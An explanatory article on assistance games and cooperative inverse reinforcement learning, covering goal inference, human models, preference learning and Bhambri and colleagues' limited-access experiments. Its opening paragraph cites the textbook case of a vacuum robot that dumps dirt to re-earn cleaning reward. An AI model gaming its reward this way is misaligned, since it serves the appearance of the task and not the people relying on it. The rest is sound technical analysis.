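# Learning what a human wants in cooperative AI when the human's behaviour is hard to observe

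## A shared task in which only the human knows the goal

In cooperative AI, a person and an AI system work towards the same result in a shared environment. The person usually knows what the result should be, but the AI system often doesn't, because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and so does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Instead of writing the goal down, designers can let the system infer it from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning, one family of methods for this, takes a record of someone's behaviour and computes which rewards that behaviour would maximise.

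Such methods use human behaviour as evidence, but they may not get enough of it. The person may act where the system cannot observe them. Training may also require more interaction than anyone will provide. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) notes that a person who acts alongside a system throughout its training may have to do so for millions of steps. Even a system that can observe everything the person does may misinterpret it.

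### The parts of a shared task

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen task in which a person and a robot prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), but she cannot tell the robot which. At every step, each of them prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right dish and 0 otherwise.

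The state describes the current situation, which here is the ingredients already on the counter. An action is one player's move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The human's policy depends on both the state and her intent, which is the dish she has in mind. The assistant is the robot in this kitchen, and other papers call it the agent or learner. Its policy can depend only on what it has seen so far. The reward scores the outcome.

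Suppose the human wants a sandwich and always starts with the meat. The assistant should then start with the bread, because if it also prepares meat, the dish will have two units of meat and no longer match the recipe. If the human starts with the bread instead, the assistant should prepare the meat. The assistant's best response, which is the policy that earns the most reward when paired with a given human policy, therefore changes here even though the dish stays the same.

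### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put these parts into one definition. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later papers mostly call it an assistance game. It is a two-player game that consists of the following elements:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S, the set of world states
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant
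- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions a_H and a_R in state s
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, of which the human alone observes the actual one, θ
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the distribution from which the starting state and θ come, known to both players
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

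The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The rewards count towards the assistant's score, but its policy may use only the history of states and actions, because seeing the rewards would reveal θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a turn-taking version in which the human moves first and the assistant can respond within the same step.

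The parameter θ can encode almost any goal. In the kitchen example, it is one of two dishes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding task, where θ could be a set of tests the finished program should pass. In the paper's experiments, θ is a house to build in the game Minecraft, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

The shared reward solves a problem with plain inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning, infers a reward for coffee and adopts that reward would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot earns reward when the human gets what she wants, and the human benefits from a better-informed assistant. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without the designer having to add separate incentives.

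*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had earlier described a closely related problem, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which also has a hidden goal and visible actions. The main difference is that the human's policy π is given as part of the problem, and it need not be good in any sense.

### What a fixed human policy simplifies

Suppose that the human follows a fixed policy π_H(a_H | s, θ). Her choice depends on the state and on what she wants, and the assistant's beliefs and plans do not affect it. The assistant can then treat her as part of the environment. To see how, put θ into the state, so that the full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. Then fold her choice into the way the world changes. After the assistant's action a_R, the probability of observing her action a_H and arriving in state s′ is

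P(s′, a_H | s, θ, a_R) = T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

while θ itself stays constant. One decision-maker remains, facing one hidden quantity. The standard name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Shah and others with the proof that solving it is equivalent to finding a best response to the fixed human policy.

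A solution is a plan in which the assistant's next action depends on what the person does. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the assistant prepares meat now, then prepares a second slice of bread if the person prepared bread, or more tomatoes if she prepared tomatoes. To follow the best plan, the assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief, which assigns a probability to every possible θ.

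Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a different reduction, one that leaves the human policy open. An imaginary coordinator decides for both players, picking an action for the assistant and, for the human, a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. This makes the problem much larger. With four choices per player (three ingredients or nothing) and two dishes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options at each step, compared with four for an assistant that faces a fixed human policy. With ten dishes it has over four million. Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid this growth. Using the coordinator's plan also requires programming the human to follow her half, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

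Fixing the human policy makes the problem smaller, but not necessarily easy. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. However, their proof uses extreme cases in which the person's actions carry practically no information about her goal until the end, when the assistant can no longer use it. They argue that in ordinary tasks, a person heading for a goal tends to reveal it early.

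The simplification also assumes that the person's behaviour does not depend on the assistant's plans, which may not be true of real people. If she chooses an action because of what the assistant will conclude from it, her behaviour changes with those plans. Malik and colleagues point out that she can then no longer be treated as a fixed part of the environment.

### Reading a goal from an action

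The human policy appears only once in the equation above, but the assistant relies on it for two jobs. It needs the policy to predict what the human will do next, so that the two of them do not both prepare the meat. This matters even when the assistant knows the dish. It also needs the policy to infer the dish from what she has already done, through Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

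The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is the belief before the action, and P(action | goal), the likelihood, is the human policy. Fern and colleagues apply this update each time the person acts. The assistant must know both what she did and how probable the same action would have been if she had wanted something else.

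Take a kitchen in which tea and coffee are equally likely. Someone who wants tea opens the left cupboard with probability 0.9, and someone who wants coffee opens it with probability 0.3. Otherwise the person opens the right one. The assistant sees the left cupboard open. For tea the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, for coffee it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the belief in tea rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. An assistant with a different model of the person draws a different conclusion from the same event:

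| Assistant's model | P(left, given tea) | P(left, given coffee) | Belief in tea after seeing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Same for both drinks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

With the model that treats the drinks alike, the assistant learns nothing, which is sometimes the right result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Both shapes need a first block, so laying it reveals nothing about the person's goal. But in the cupboard case, the action does carry information, and the assistant's model discards it.

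The reversed model does more harm, and on average each additional morning takes its belief further from the truth, whichever drink the person wants. Suppose the person wants the same drink the next morning and opens the left cupboard again. The belief in tea then goes to 0.9 with the correct model and to 0.1 with the reversed model.

### Two meanings of limited access

Limited access to a human's policy can therefore mean that the assistant does not see her actions, or that it sees them but does not know how they depend on her goals.

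Unseen actions often leave traces. Fern and colleagues give a version of the update for an assistant that observes only how the state changes. It adds up over all the actions that could have produced the change:

P(goal | change from s to s′) ∝ P(goal) × Σ_a π(a | s, goal) × T(s′ | s, a)

Suppose the assistant doesn't see which cupboard the person opens but later finds a mug on the counter, and that a mug appears with probability 0.8 after a visit to the left cupboard and 0.4 after a visit to the right. The probability of a mug is then 0.76 if the person wants tea and 0.52 if she wants coffee, so the assistant's belief that she wants tea is 0.59. The mug is weaker evidence than the open door, but it also favours tea. Bhambri and colleagues measure this kind of access as the share of training episodes in which the assistant may obtain the human's real actions.

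A separate problem arises when the assistant does not know how the person's goals relate to their actions, and observing the actions more clearly does not solve it. In the cupboard example, the correct and the reversed model both imply that the left door opens on 60% of mornings, so a log of door openings alone could not distinguish them, however long it was. Also recording which drink the person ended up with would make it possible to tell the models apart. Fern and colleagues estimate the human policy from this kind of record. They store the goal reached at the end of each episode and count how often the person took each action on the way there. They warn that these counts can take a long time to become accurate, and that the assistant may perform poorly in the meantime.

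Much of the research assumes that the link between a person's goal and their behaviour is known. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), earlier work on assistance could account for a person's biases when the designer knew them in advance. When the biases are unknown, the assistant has to infer them along with the goal.

### Two common sources of a human model

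One way to supply the missing link is to assume it. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, under which people tend to choose better actions but make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones:

π_H(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards, and β sets how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, she sticks more closely to the best actions and, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, chooses evenly among those that tie.

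The cupboard figures fit this form. With β = 1, the left cupboard must be worth about 2.2 units of reward more than the right one to a person who wants tea, and about 0.85 units less to one who wants coffee. An assistant that uses these values but sets β to 2 will expect the person to open the left door with probability 0.99 if they want tea and 0.16 if they want coffee. After seeing the left door opened once, it assigns tea a probability of 0.86 instead of the correct 0.75, so it is overconfident despite being right about what the person values.

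Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this sensitivity in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, choosing her path to teach it where the rewards were. The robot then acted on what it had inferred. They varied λ, which plays the role of β in the robot's model of the human, and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knows θ. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, the robot treats her path as unrelated to her goal and learns nothing. At very high values, it expects her path to be perfect, and because many different rewards share the same perfect path, she cannot show it which one she has in mind. The simulated human was an algorithm built around the robot's method of inference, so the result does not show which value would suit real people.

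The other common source for a model of the human is data. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict a person's actions from recorded examples, just as a classifier is trained on labelled pictures, and it doesn't assume that people are rational. Bhambri and colleagues name it as a possible way to model the human in their setting. If the recordings leave out the goal, a model of the tea and coffee drinker will learn that she opens the left cupboard 60% of the time. This helps predict her next move, but the model predicts the same figure for both drinks, so it can't be used to infer which one she wants. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by making the goal an input to their imitation-based model of the human.

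### Intent, policy and preference

For methods that ask the person to judge behaviour instead of watching her act, it helps to distinguish intent, policy and preference. Her intent is what she wants from the task, which here is tea. Her policy is how she acts on that intent, for example by going to the left cupboard nine times out of ten. A preference is a judgement between alternatives, such as wanting the assistant to boil the water rather than follow her to the cupboard. Her own actions may never reveal that preference, because it concerns what the assistant does. Bhambri and colleagues likewise distinguish a person's preferences over the whole team's behaviour from the constraints on her own policy.

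In a preference comparison, the person sees two short stretches of behaviour and says which one she prefers. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) these are brief video clips, and she may also call them equally good or say that she cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data. The method then looks for a reward function that would explain her answers. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

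P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two clips' rewards, each summed over all the steps in the clip. If they are equal, the model predicts an even split. If clip 1 leads by one unit, the model predicts that the person will choose it with probability 0.73, and if it leads by two, 0.88. Chess uses the same principle to estimate who will win from the gap between two players' Elo scores. A program fits the reward function by adjusting it to make the person's answers as probable as possible. *PrefMoE* (2026) still builds on this formula and records a tie as 0.5, halfway between the two answers.

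The Bradley–Terry formula is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. An answer to a comparison is therefore another human action, and to interpret it the assistant must again assume how what the person wants affects what she does. The assistant still needs her other actions when the clips show a person and an assistant working together, because each clip must include the person's actions. If the assistant cannot obtain the real ones, it must make them up.

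## Access as a budget, and what happens when it runs out

How much the assistant has to guess about the person's behaviour depends on how much it can find out, which ranges from her whole policy to nothing.

### From the whole policy to nothing

| What the assistant obtains | What it can work out | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Her whole policy | How likely she is to take any action in any state | In some cases, her goal |
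| Recorded trajectories | How she tends to act in the states she passed through | Her behaviour in states she rarely or never reached |
| Her actions at chosen states | How she tends to act in those states | Her behaviour everywhere else |
| Comparisons only | Which outcomes she prefers | How she will act |
| Resulting states only | Which actions could have led there, and how likely each was | Which of those actions she took |
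| Nothing | Only what its designers assumed | Any evidence about this person |

The table runs from most access to least, but the order of neighbouring rows can change. Suppose the kettle is broken on 2% of mornings, and the assistant needs to know what the tea drinker does then. A record of 100 mornings will contain about two examples. If the assistant can present her with a broken kettle at any time, 50 trials give it as many examples as a record of about 2,500 mornings, because most of the actions in the record have nothing to do with broken kettles.

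Comparisons and resulting states are also hard to rank against each other, because comparisons are evidence about the human's preferences and resulting states are mainly evidence about her policy.

### The share of episodes with real human actions

Bhambri and colleagues reduced access to a single number. In the 2024 revision of their paper, they define it as

access = Q / N

where N is the number of training episodes and Q is the number of episodes in which the assistant may obtain the person's real actions. An episode is one run through the task from start to finish. If the person takes part in 50 out of 100 episodes, access is 50%.

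The budget is a compromise between two ways of training. In one, the person acts alongside the assistant throughout. In the other, a simulator generates the assistant's actions from the policy it is learning and the person's actions from an imagined human policy. The person then only has to judge clips, but the assistant needs some model of how she acts as well as of what she prefers. With a budget, the assistant uses her real actions until the budget runs out and imagined ones after that.

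Even at 100% access, the assistant doesn't have her whole policy, because it receives only one action in each state that training visits. It doesn't receive the probabilities behind that action or learn what she would do in other states.

Two assistants can also have the same access and learn very different amounts. Suppose each has 50% access, meaning it may obtain the person's actions in 50 of 100 episodes. One assistant uses up its budget in the first 50, while it is still clumsy, so it mostly sees how she acts in situations that a competent partner would have avoided. The other saves its budget for the last 50 and sees how she acts when things are going well, but by then it has spent half its training learning what she wants from clips with made-up human actions.

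It also matters which states the budget covers. Suppose that in each ten-step episode, a person walks down a corridor for nine steps and chooses between two doors on the tenth. Over 100 episodes she takes 1,000 actions, and the assistant may observe 100 of them, or 10%. If it observes ten whole episodes, it sees ten door choices. If it observes only the tenth step of every episode, it sees 100. If it observes only steps in the corridor, it sees none. If she takes the left door 70% of the time, the assistant's estimate of that figure will typically be off by about 14 percentage points after ten door choices and by about 5 after 100. Q/N counts whole episodes, so it describes only the case in which the assistant observes ten complete ones.

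The unit used to measure the budget also matters. Bhambri and colleagues define access in episodes, but their algorithm compares the budget with the number of time steps so far. The two measures agree only if episodes are about equally long. If an assistant crashes after 20 steps in each of its first 50 episodes and survives for 200 steps in each of the next 50, the first half of the episodes contains only 9% of the steps.

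### How the modified algorithm works

To test what limited access does, Bhambri and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm for learning from preference comparisons. *PEBBLE* (2021) introduced it for a single agent whose human teacher watches and answers questions but takes no part in the task. The adapted version goes through these steps:

1. Exploration. Before asking anything, the assistant tries to reach as many different states as it can. The reason for this phase is that a teacher finds it hard to judge clips of an agent that is merely acting at random.
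2. Comparison queries. At regular intervals, the algorithm takes pairs of clips from a store of past experience, called the replay buffer, and asks the human to compare them.
3. Reward fitting. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the algorithm trains a neural network on the human's answers to predict the reward of each step.
4. Relabelling. Every step in the replay buffer carries a reward that an earlier version of the network predicted. The algorithm replaces all of these with the new network's predictions.
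5. Acting. At each time step, the assistant chooses its own action. If any budget is left, the algorithm obtains the human's action from her real policy. If not, it picks one at random from all the actions open to her. It then stores the state, both actions, the state that follows and the predicted reward.
6. Policy learning. The assistant improves its policy on samples from the replay buffer, using soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that can learn from old experience as well as new.

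Steps 2 to 6 repeat until training ends. The budget check in step 5 is the main change for limited access, and the networks stay the same.

Relabelling keeps the stored rewards up to date, but the algorithm has no equivalent for human actions. Once the budget is gone, each new step adds another random action to the replay buffer, where it stays. The algorithm also does not learn from the real actions it has already stored. By the time the budget runs out, the buffer holds many states paired with the person's action in each, which is the data that behaviour cloning needs.

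The settings they report for PEBBLE show how the person's effort divides between judging and acting:

| Setting | Highway tasks | Cheetah task |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps between question sessions | 500 | 10,000 |
| Comparisons per session | 25 | 14 |
| Comparisons in total | 800 | 1,400 |
| Steps per clip | 30 | 50 |

In the Cheetah task, a person who compares 1,400 pairs of 50-step clips watches 140,000 steps. Training takes about a million steps, since the paper equates the first 100,000 with a 10% budget. A person who acted throughout training would therefore perform about seven times as many steps as she would watch if she compared clips, and she would have to make a decision at each step.

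### Two variants that need fewer answers

Bhambri and colleagues made the same changes to two other algorithms, both of which build on PEBBLE and are designed to learn more from each answer.

RUNE comes from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022). It trains several reward networks on the same answers, starting each from different random values, and pays the agent a bonus for going where they disagree:

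total reward = mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

Disagreement suggests that the teacher has said little about that part of the task, so the bonus leads the agent to collect experience worth asking about. The bonus's weight, β, shrinks during training. Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks with three reward networks and a scripted teacher. With 5,000 comparisons per task, the final success rate rose from 0.94 with PEBBLE alone to 0.99 with RUNE added for opening a drawer, and from 0.66 to 0.8 for unlocking a door. The door results had a standard deviation of about 0.4 over five runs, so that gain could easily be chance.

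*SURF* (2022) reduces the number of questions put to the teacher by treating the reward network's prediction of which of two unlabelled clips she would prefer as her answer when its confidence is high enough. It also produces extra training examples by altering existing clips. Bhambri and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.95 and used four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

RUNE changes where the assistant explores and SURF changes how many labels it has, but neither gives the assistant any information about how the human acts. When the budget runs out, both variants fill in random human actions, as PEBBLE does. So if all three fail without access, that is weaker evidence than the failure of three unrelated methods would be.

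### Three highway tasks and a shared body

Bhambri and colleagues use Specified Orchestration as the reference case for their experiments, with nothing about the human's behaviour missing. The human has one policy in mind for the team and follows it in every episode, and the assistant can obtain her actions until training ends. Because her policy is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary single-agent problem, though it still has to learn from comparisons what she wants and then learn to do it.

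They describe Specified Orchestration as a loose upper bound on performance. It bounds only the algorithms they tested, because a better algorithm with less access might still outperform PEBBLE with full access.

Three of the tasks take place on a simulated three-lane highway. The human drives one car and the assistant drives another, which has to overtake hers. In one version, both cars start in the left lane, and she wants the assistant to pass her in the far right lane instead of the middle one. The reward function that stands in for her wishes depends on where the two cars are relative to each other:

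| Position of the assistant's car | Reward |
|---|---|
| Behind her, in her lane | −0.5 |
| In the middle lane, at least 10 units behind | −0.25 |
| In the middle lane, less than 10 units away | −1 |
| In the middle lane, at least 10 units ahead | 0.5 |
| In the far right lane | 0.25 |
| Ahead of her, in her lane | 1 |

If her car holds its lane and speed, the assistant can earn the highest reward by moving right, passing her and moving back. If random steering and throttle commands replace her driving, the same manoeuvre can end with the assistant ahead of her, behind her or in a different lane. In the other two versions, the cars start in the right lane or the middle lane, and the assistant should pass on the left.

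The fourth task uses Cheetah, a simulated running body. The human controls the front joints and the assistant controls the back ones, so neither can make it run alone. Bhambri and colleagues built four more shared bodies (Ant, Walker, Swimmer and Hopper) but tested those only with full access to a single human policy.

The experiments used a simulated human and no real participants. Its behaviour came from a single agent that was trained with the true reward to control everything, and only the human's part of that behaviour was kept. A script answered the comparison questions by adding up the true reward of each clip and choosing the higher total, or choosing at random if the totals were tied. Unlike a real person, this simulated human never gets tired, changes its mind or misjudges a clip.

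The experiments included three levels of access. With full access, the assistant could always obtain the human's actions. With partial access, the budget was 50% in the highway tasks and 10% in the Cheetah task, which covered the first 100,000 steps. With no access, the human's actions were random from the start. Each combination had three runs, and the results appear as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

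With full access, all three algorithms reached returns the authors call optimal, and RUNE consistently did better than the other two on the shared bodies. With no access, all three did much worse in all four tasks. With partial access, performance fell sharply as soon as the real actions ran out, which surprised the authors.

Three runs are too few to estimate how much results vary between runs, but the drop appeared with every algorithm and in every task, so it is probably not due to chance. It is harder to say how much access an assistant needs, because each task had only one intermediate budget. The results don't show whether 80% would have been enough on the highway, and they can't be used to compare the highway with Cheetah because the two tasks had different budgets.

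### Clips that rarely show what the person wants

Bhambri and colleagues observed that limited access severely impaired reward learning. One likely reason is that the assistant runs out of good clips to ask about.

The paper describes a robot with two arms, one holding a peg and the other a plate with a hole. The human controls the peg arm and wants the robot to hold the plate level and approach slowly. She can't demonstrate this while controlling the peg arm, but she can compare clips. If the clips contain her real movements, the peg arrives where she intended and she can judge what the plate does. If the peg arm moves at random, she may have to choose between two clips in which the peg never gets near the plate.

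A small calculation shows how rare good clips can become. Suppose the intended behaviour takes five steps, and at each step the human must take the right one of four actions. Random choices get all five right with probability

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

even if the assistant does its own part perfectly. The 1,400 comparisons of the Cheetah task would show 2,800 clips, and on average fewer than three of them would contain the intended behaviour. The human can't express a preference for something she never sees.

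An imperfect model of the human would help a lot. If the imagined human takes the right action half the time, one clip in 32 shows the full behaviour, compared with about one in three if she takes it 80% of the time.

The calculation is too pessimistic for tasks that reward partial success. Random choices get at least three of the five steps right in about 10% of clips. If a clip with three correct steps earns more than a clip with one, the assistant can still learn from the human's answer. The simulated human in these experiments could tell such clips apart because she compared exact totals of a reward that changes gradually as behaviour improves. Even so, the reward network is trained on few examples of the behaviour that matters most, and its predictions there may be poor. A task that rewards only complete success would be much harder.

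The timing of the questions made the partial-access runs in the Cheetah task worse. With one session every 10,000 steps, the assistant had asked only about 140 of its 1,400 questions when the access budget ran out. It asked the other 1,260 while the replay buffer was filling with random human actions. By the end of training, about nine in ten stored steps contained a random human action.

### Learning the right response to the wrong partner

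Even if the assistant learned from better comparisons exactly what the human wants, it could still learn the wrong policy by practising with a partner that behaves differently from the human.

Suppose the assistant can either help a human lift a heavy table or work on something else alone. Lifting gives a reward of 10 if the human lifts too and −5 if she does not. Working alone gives a reward of 2 either way. The assistant knows all of these values. The real human always lifts, so the assistant should lift too and get 10.

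During training, however, the imagined human picks one of four actions at random, and only one of the four is lifting. The assistant's expected reward for lifting is then

1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × (−5) = −1.25

This is less than 2, so the assistant learns to work alone, which is the best response to the partner it trained with. When it meets the real human, it leaves her standing at the table and gives up 8 units of reward each time. Asking more questions about her preferences would not help, because the assistant already has the correct rewards.

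If the imagined human lifts with probability p, lifting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. This exceeds 2 when p is greater than 7/15, or about 0.47. An assistant whose model predicts that she lifts only half the time will therefore choose to lift, and it will earn the full 10 when the real human lifts too. A rough model is enough here because the assistant only has to choose between two options, and many different predictions lead to the same choice.

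How rough the model can be depends on the stakes. If the penalty for lifting without the human were 50 instead of 5, because the table would fall on someone, p would have to exceed 52/60, or about 0.87. The assistant would then need a much better model before it learned to help.

The same example shows how real experience can lose its influence after a budget runs out. Suppose the assistant learns from everything in its replay buffer equally, and a share w of the stored episodes contains the real human. She always lifts and the random human lifts a quarter of the time, so the stored record shows lifting with frequency

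p = w + (1 − w)/4

The recorded lifting rate exceeds 7/15 when access, w, is greater than 13/45, or about 0.29. With 50% access, the human lifts 62.5% of the time in the record, and the assistant lifts. With 10% access, she lifts 32.5% of the time in the record, and the assistant works alone. An assistant that starts with 100 real episodes first learns to lift. After about 247 further episodes with the random human, it switches to working alone, even though the person it is supposed to help has not changed.

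In this game, an algorithm could avoid the problem by stopping when the budget ran out and keeping the policy it had learned with the real human. In a longer task, the assistant may not have learned enough by then. It would have to keep learning from its stored experience with the real human, or use that experience to build a model of the human.

### What the learning curves measure

The lifting game also raises the question of which human policy was acting when Bhambri and colleagues measured performance in their experiments. They measured it as total reward per episode, but they do not state in the main text or the appendix whether the human policy in those episodes was the real one or the random one after the budget ran out.

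The choice can reverse a comparison between two assistants:

| Assistant | Reward with the real human | Average reward with the random human |
|---|---|---|
| Always lifts | 10 | −1.25 |
| Always works alone | 2 | 2 |

The assistant that always lifts is better for the person it is meant to help, but it would score worse in a test with a random partner. If the curves come from episodes with random human actions, those actions cause part of the drop, regardless of what the assistant learned. A running body whose front joints move at random will run badly even if the assistant controls the back joints perfectly.

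The speed of the drop suggests that the assistant's partner changed suddenly in the measured episodes. When the budget ran out, almost everything in the replay buffer was still real experience, so one would expect the assistant's policy to get worse gradually, as it does in the lifting game. Instead, the curves fell at once. Very fast relearning could also produce a steep drop, so the shape of the curves alone can't show which explanation is right. Pairing each assistant from the three levels of access with the real human policy would test this directly.

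The experiments also cannot separate the effect of poor comparisons from that of training with the wrong partner, because random human actions cause both. Giving the assistant the true reward function and training it with a random human could isolate the effect of the partner. Learning the reward function from clips with random human actions, then training the assistant with the real human policy, could isolate the effect of the comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues report neither experiment.

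They conclude that an assistant with limited access needs an explicit model of the human. The lifting game supports this, but the experiments do not test it, because none of the runs used such a model. Random action is close to the worst substitute for a skilled human, and the assistant with partial access kept using it even though its replay buffer held 100,000 steps of her real behaviour. The results therefore show how much random substitution lowers performance. Limited access itself could lower performance much less if a simple model of the human worked well. It could also lower it more with real people, who get tired, make mistakes in comparisons and do not follow a fixed policy.

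### Work since 2023

No later published test of this budget is known. Other researchers have continued to study preference learning in teams, but mostly under different conditions.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) presents a method that gives each agent in a team its own teacher. The algorithm learns a reward model for each agent from its teacher's comparisons of clips, and uses the sum of these models as the team's reward. As in PEBBLE, it relabels its stored experience whenever the reward changes. It also penalises a reward model when a clip that one agent's teacher prefers lowers the team's predicted return. All the agents learn together, so their actions are always available and the algorithm never has to invent a missing partner's behaviour.

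Other methods, such as *O-MAPL*, learn team behaviour from preferences over recorded data. One of the guarantees that Nika, Mandal and colleagues prove in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires the data to adequately represent every policy of interest. A replay buffer full of random human actions is unlikely to represent a skilled human's policy well enough to meet that condition.

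*CooT* (2025) comes closer to the problem of an unfamiliar partner. It trains a model on recorded games in which artificial agents with different hidden preferences play with partners that respond optimally to each of them. When the model meets a new partner, it predicts the best response from what that partner did in earlier episodes, without further training. This replaces random guesses with evidence about the individual partner, but the model must first observe those earlier episodes.

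## What a fully observed policy still leaves unknown

Suppose the access budget never runs out and the assistant knows how the person acts in every state. It can then predict her next move as well as anyone could, but it may still not know what she wants, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

### The rewards that fit a policy

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed human policy would be optimal. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, use a test for membership that Ng and Russell published in 2000. For a person who acts alone, with rewards that depend only on the state, the test is

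(P_π − P_b)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action b

- r lists the reward of each state.
- P_π is a table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state when she follows her policy π.
- (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward she can expect from there if she keeps to her policy. I is the identity matrix.
- P_b is the same kind of table for a single step in which she takes action b instead.
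- The inequality has to hold in every state.

In words, she can't gain by taking a different action once and then going back to her policy.

Suppose a person comes to a fork and turns left. The left path leads to a bakery and the right one to a park, and she stays wherever she arrives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying at a place with reward r per step has a value of 10r, so turning left is optimal if 10 × r(bakery) ≥ 10 × r(park). Her choice is therefore consistent with every reward function that makes the bakery at least as good as the park. The reward at the fork can be anything, because she receives it whichever way she turns.

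A constant reward is consistent with any observed policy. If every state has a reward of 1, every state has a value of 10, and no turn is better than another. Positive rescaling makes no difference either, because doubling all the rewards doubles both sides of the comparison. Adding 3 to every reward adds 30 to the value of every state, which cancels out. Unlike the constant reward, the rescaled and shifted rewards make the same behaviour optimal as the original, so the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart.

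*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, points out that adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If each step of a walk home has a reward of −1, the shortest route is best. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, so the longest route becomes best.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls this kind of ambiguity representational and regards it as unavoidable but superficial. The paper distinguishes it from experimental ambiguity, which arises because the observer has seen the person in too few environments. For example, seeing her turn left at the fork doesn't tell the observer how much she would like a café that neither path leads to. The paper shows that a learner can remove experimental ambiguity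 by choosing the right environments, provided the person behaves optimally.

### Three explanations for a left turn

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people behave optimally. They ask whether an assistant with perfect knowledge of the human policy and the environment could work out the reward.

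The first premise is that behaviour has two sources, a reward and a way of planning. In the equation p(R) = π, the planner p turns the reward R into the policy π. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The assistant knows the policy but not the reward or the planner.

The second premise is that many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. Three of them fit the person at the fork:

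| What she wants | How she plans | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To go left | Picks the best option | Turns left |
| To go right | Picks the worst option | Turns left |
| Nothing in particular | Turns left whatever she wants | Turns left |

Watching her elsewhere doesn't rule out the second explanation. If a fallen tree blocks the left path, someone who wants the bakery and plans well will take a detour to the bakery, and so will someone who wants the park but always does the worst thing for that goal. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

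This matters for an assistant that has to act. Suppose it can drive the person to either place, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Choosing wrongly leaves her 2 worse off than choosing correctly, which is a regret of 2. If the assistant can't rule out either goal, its best guarantee comes from tossing a coin, which gives an average regret of 1 whichever goal is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this form, that for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

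The third premise is that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy for such problems, does not single out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, a program for any matching pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three explanations in the table come close to that minimum. Given a program for the policy, it takes little extra code to write a planner that always outputs it. It also takes little to write a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which, applied to her whole life, would mean that she wanted all her mistakes.

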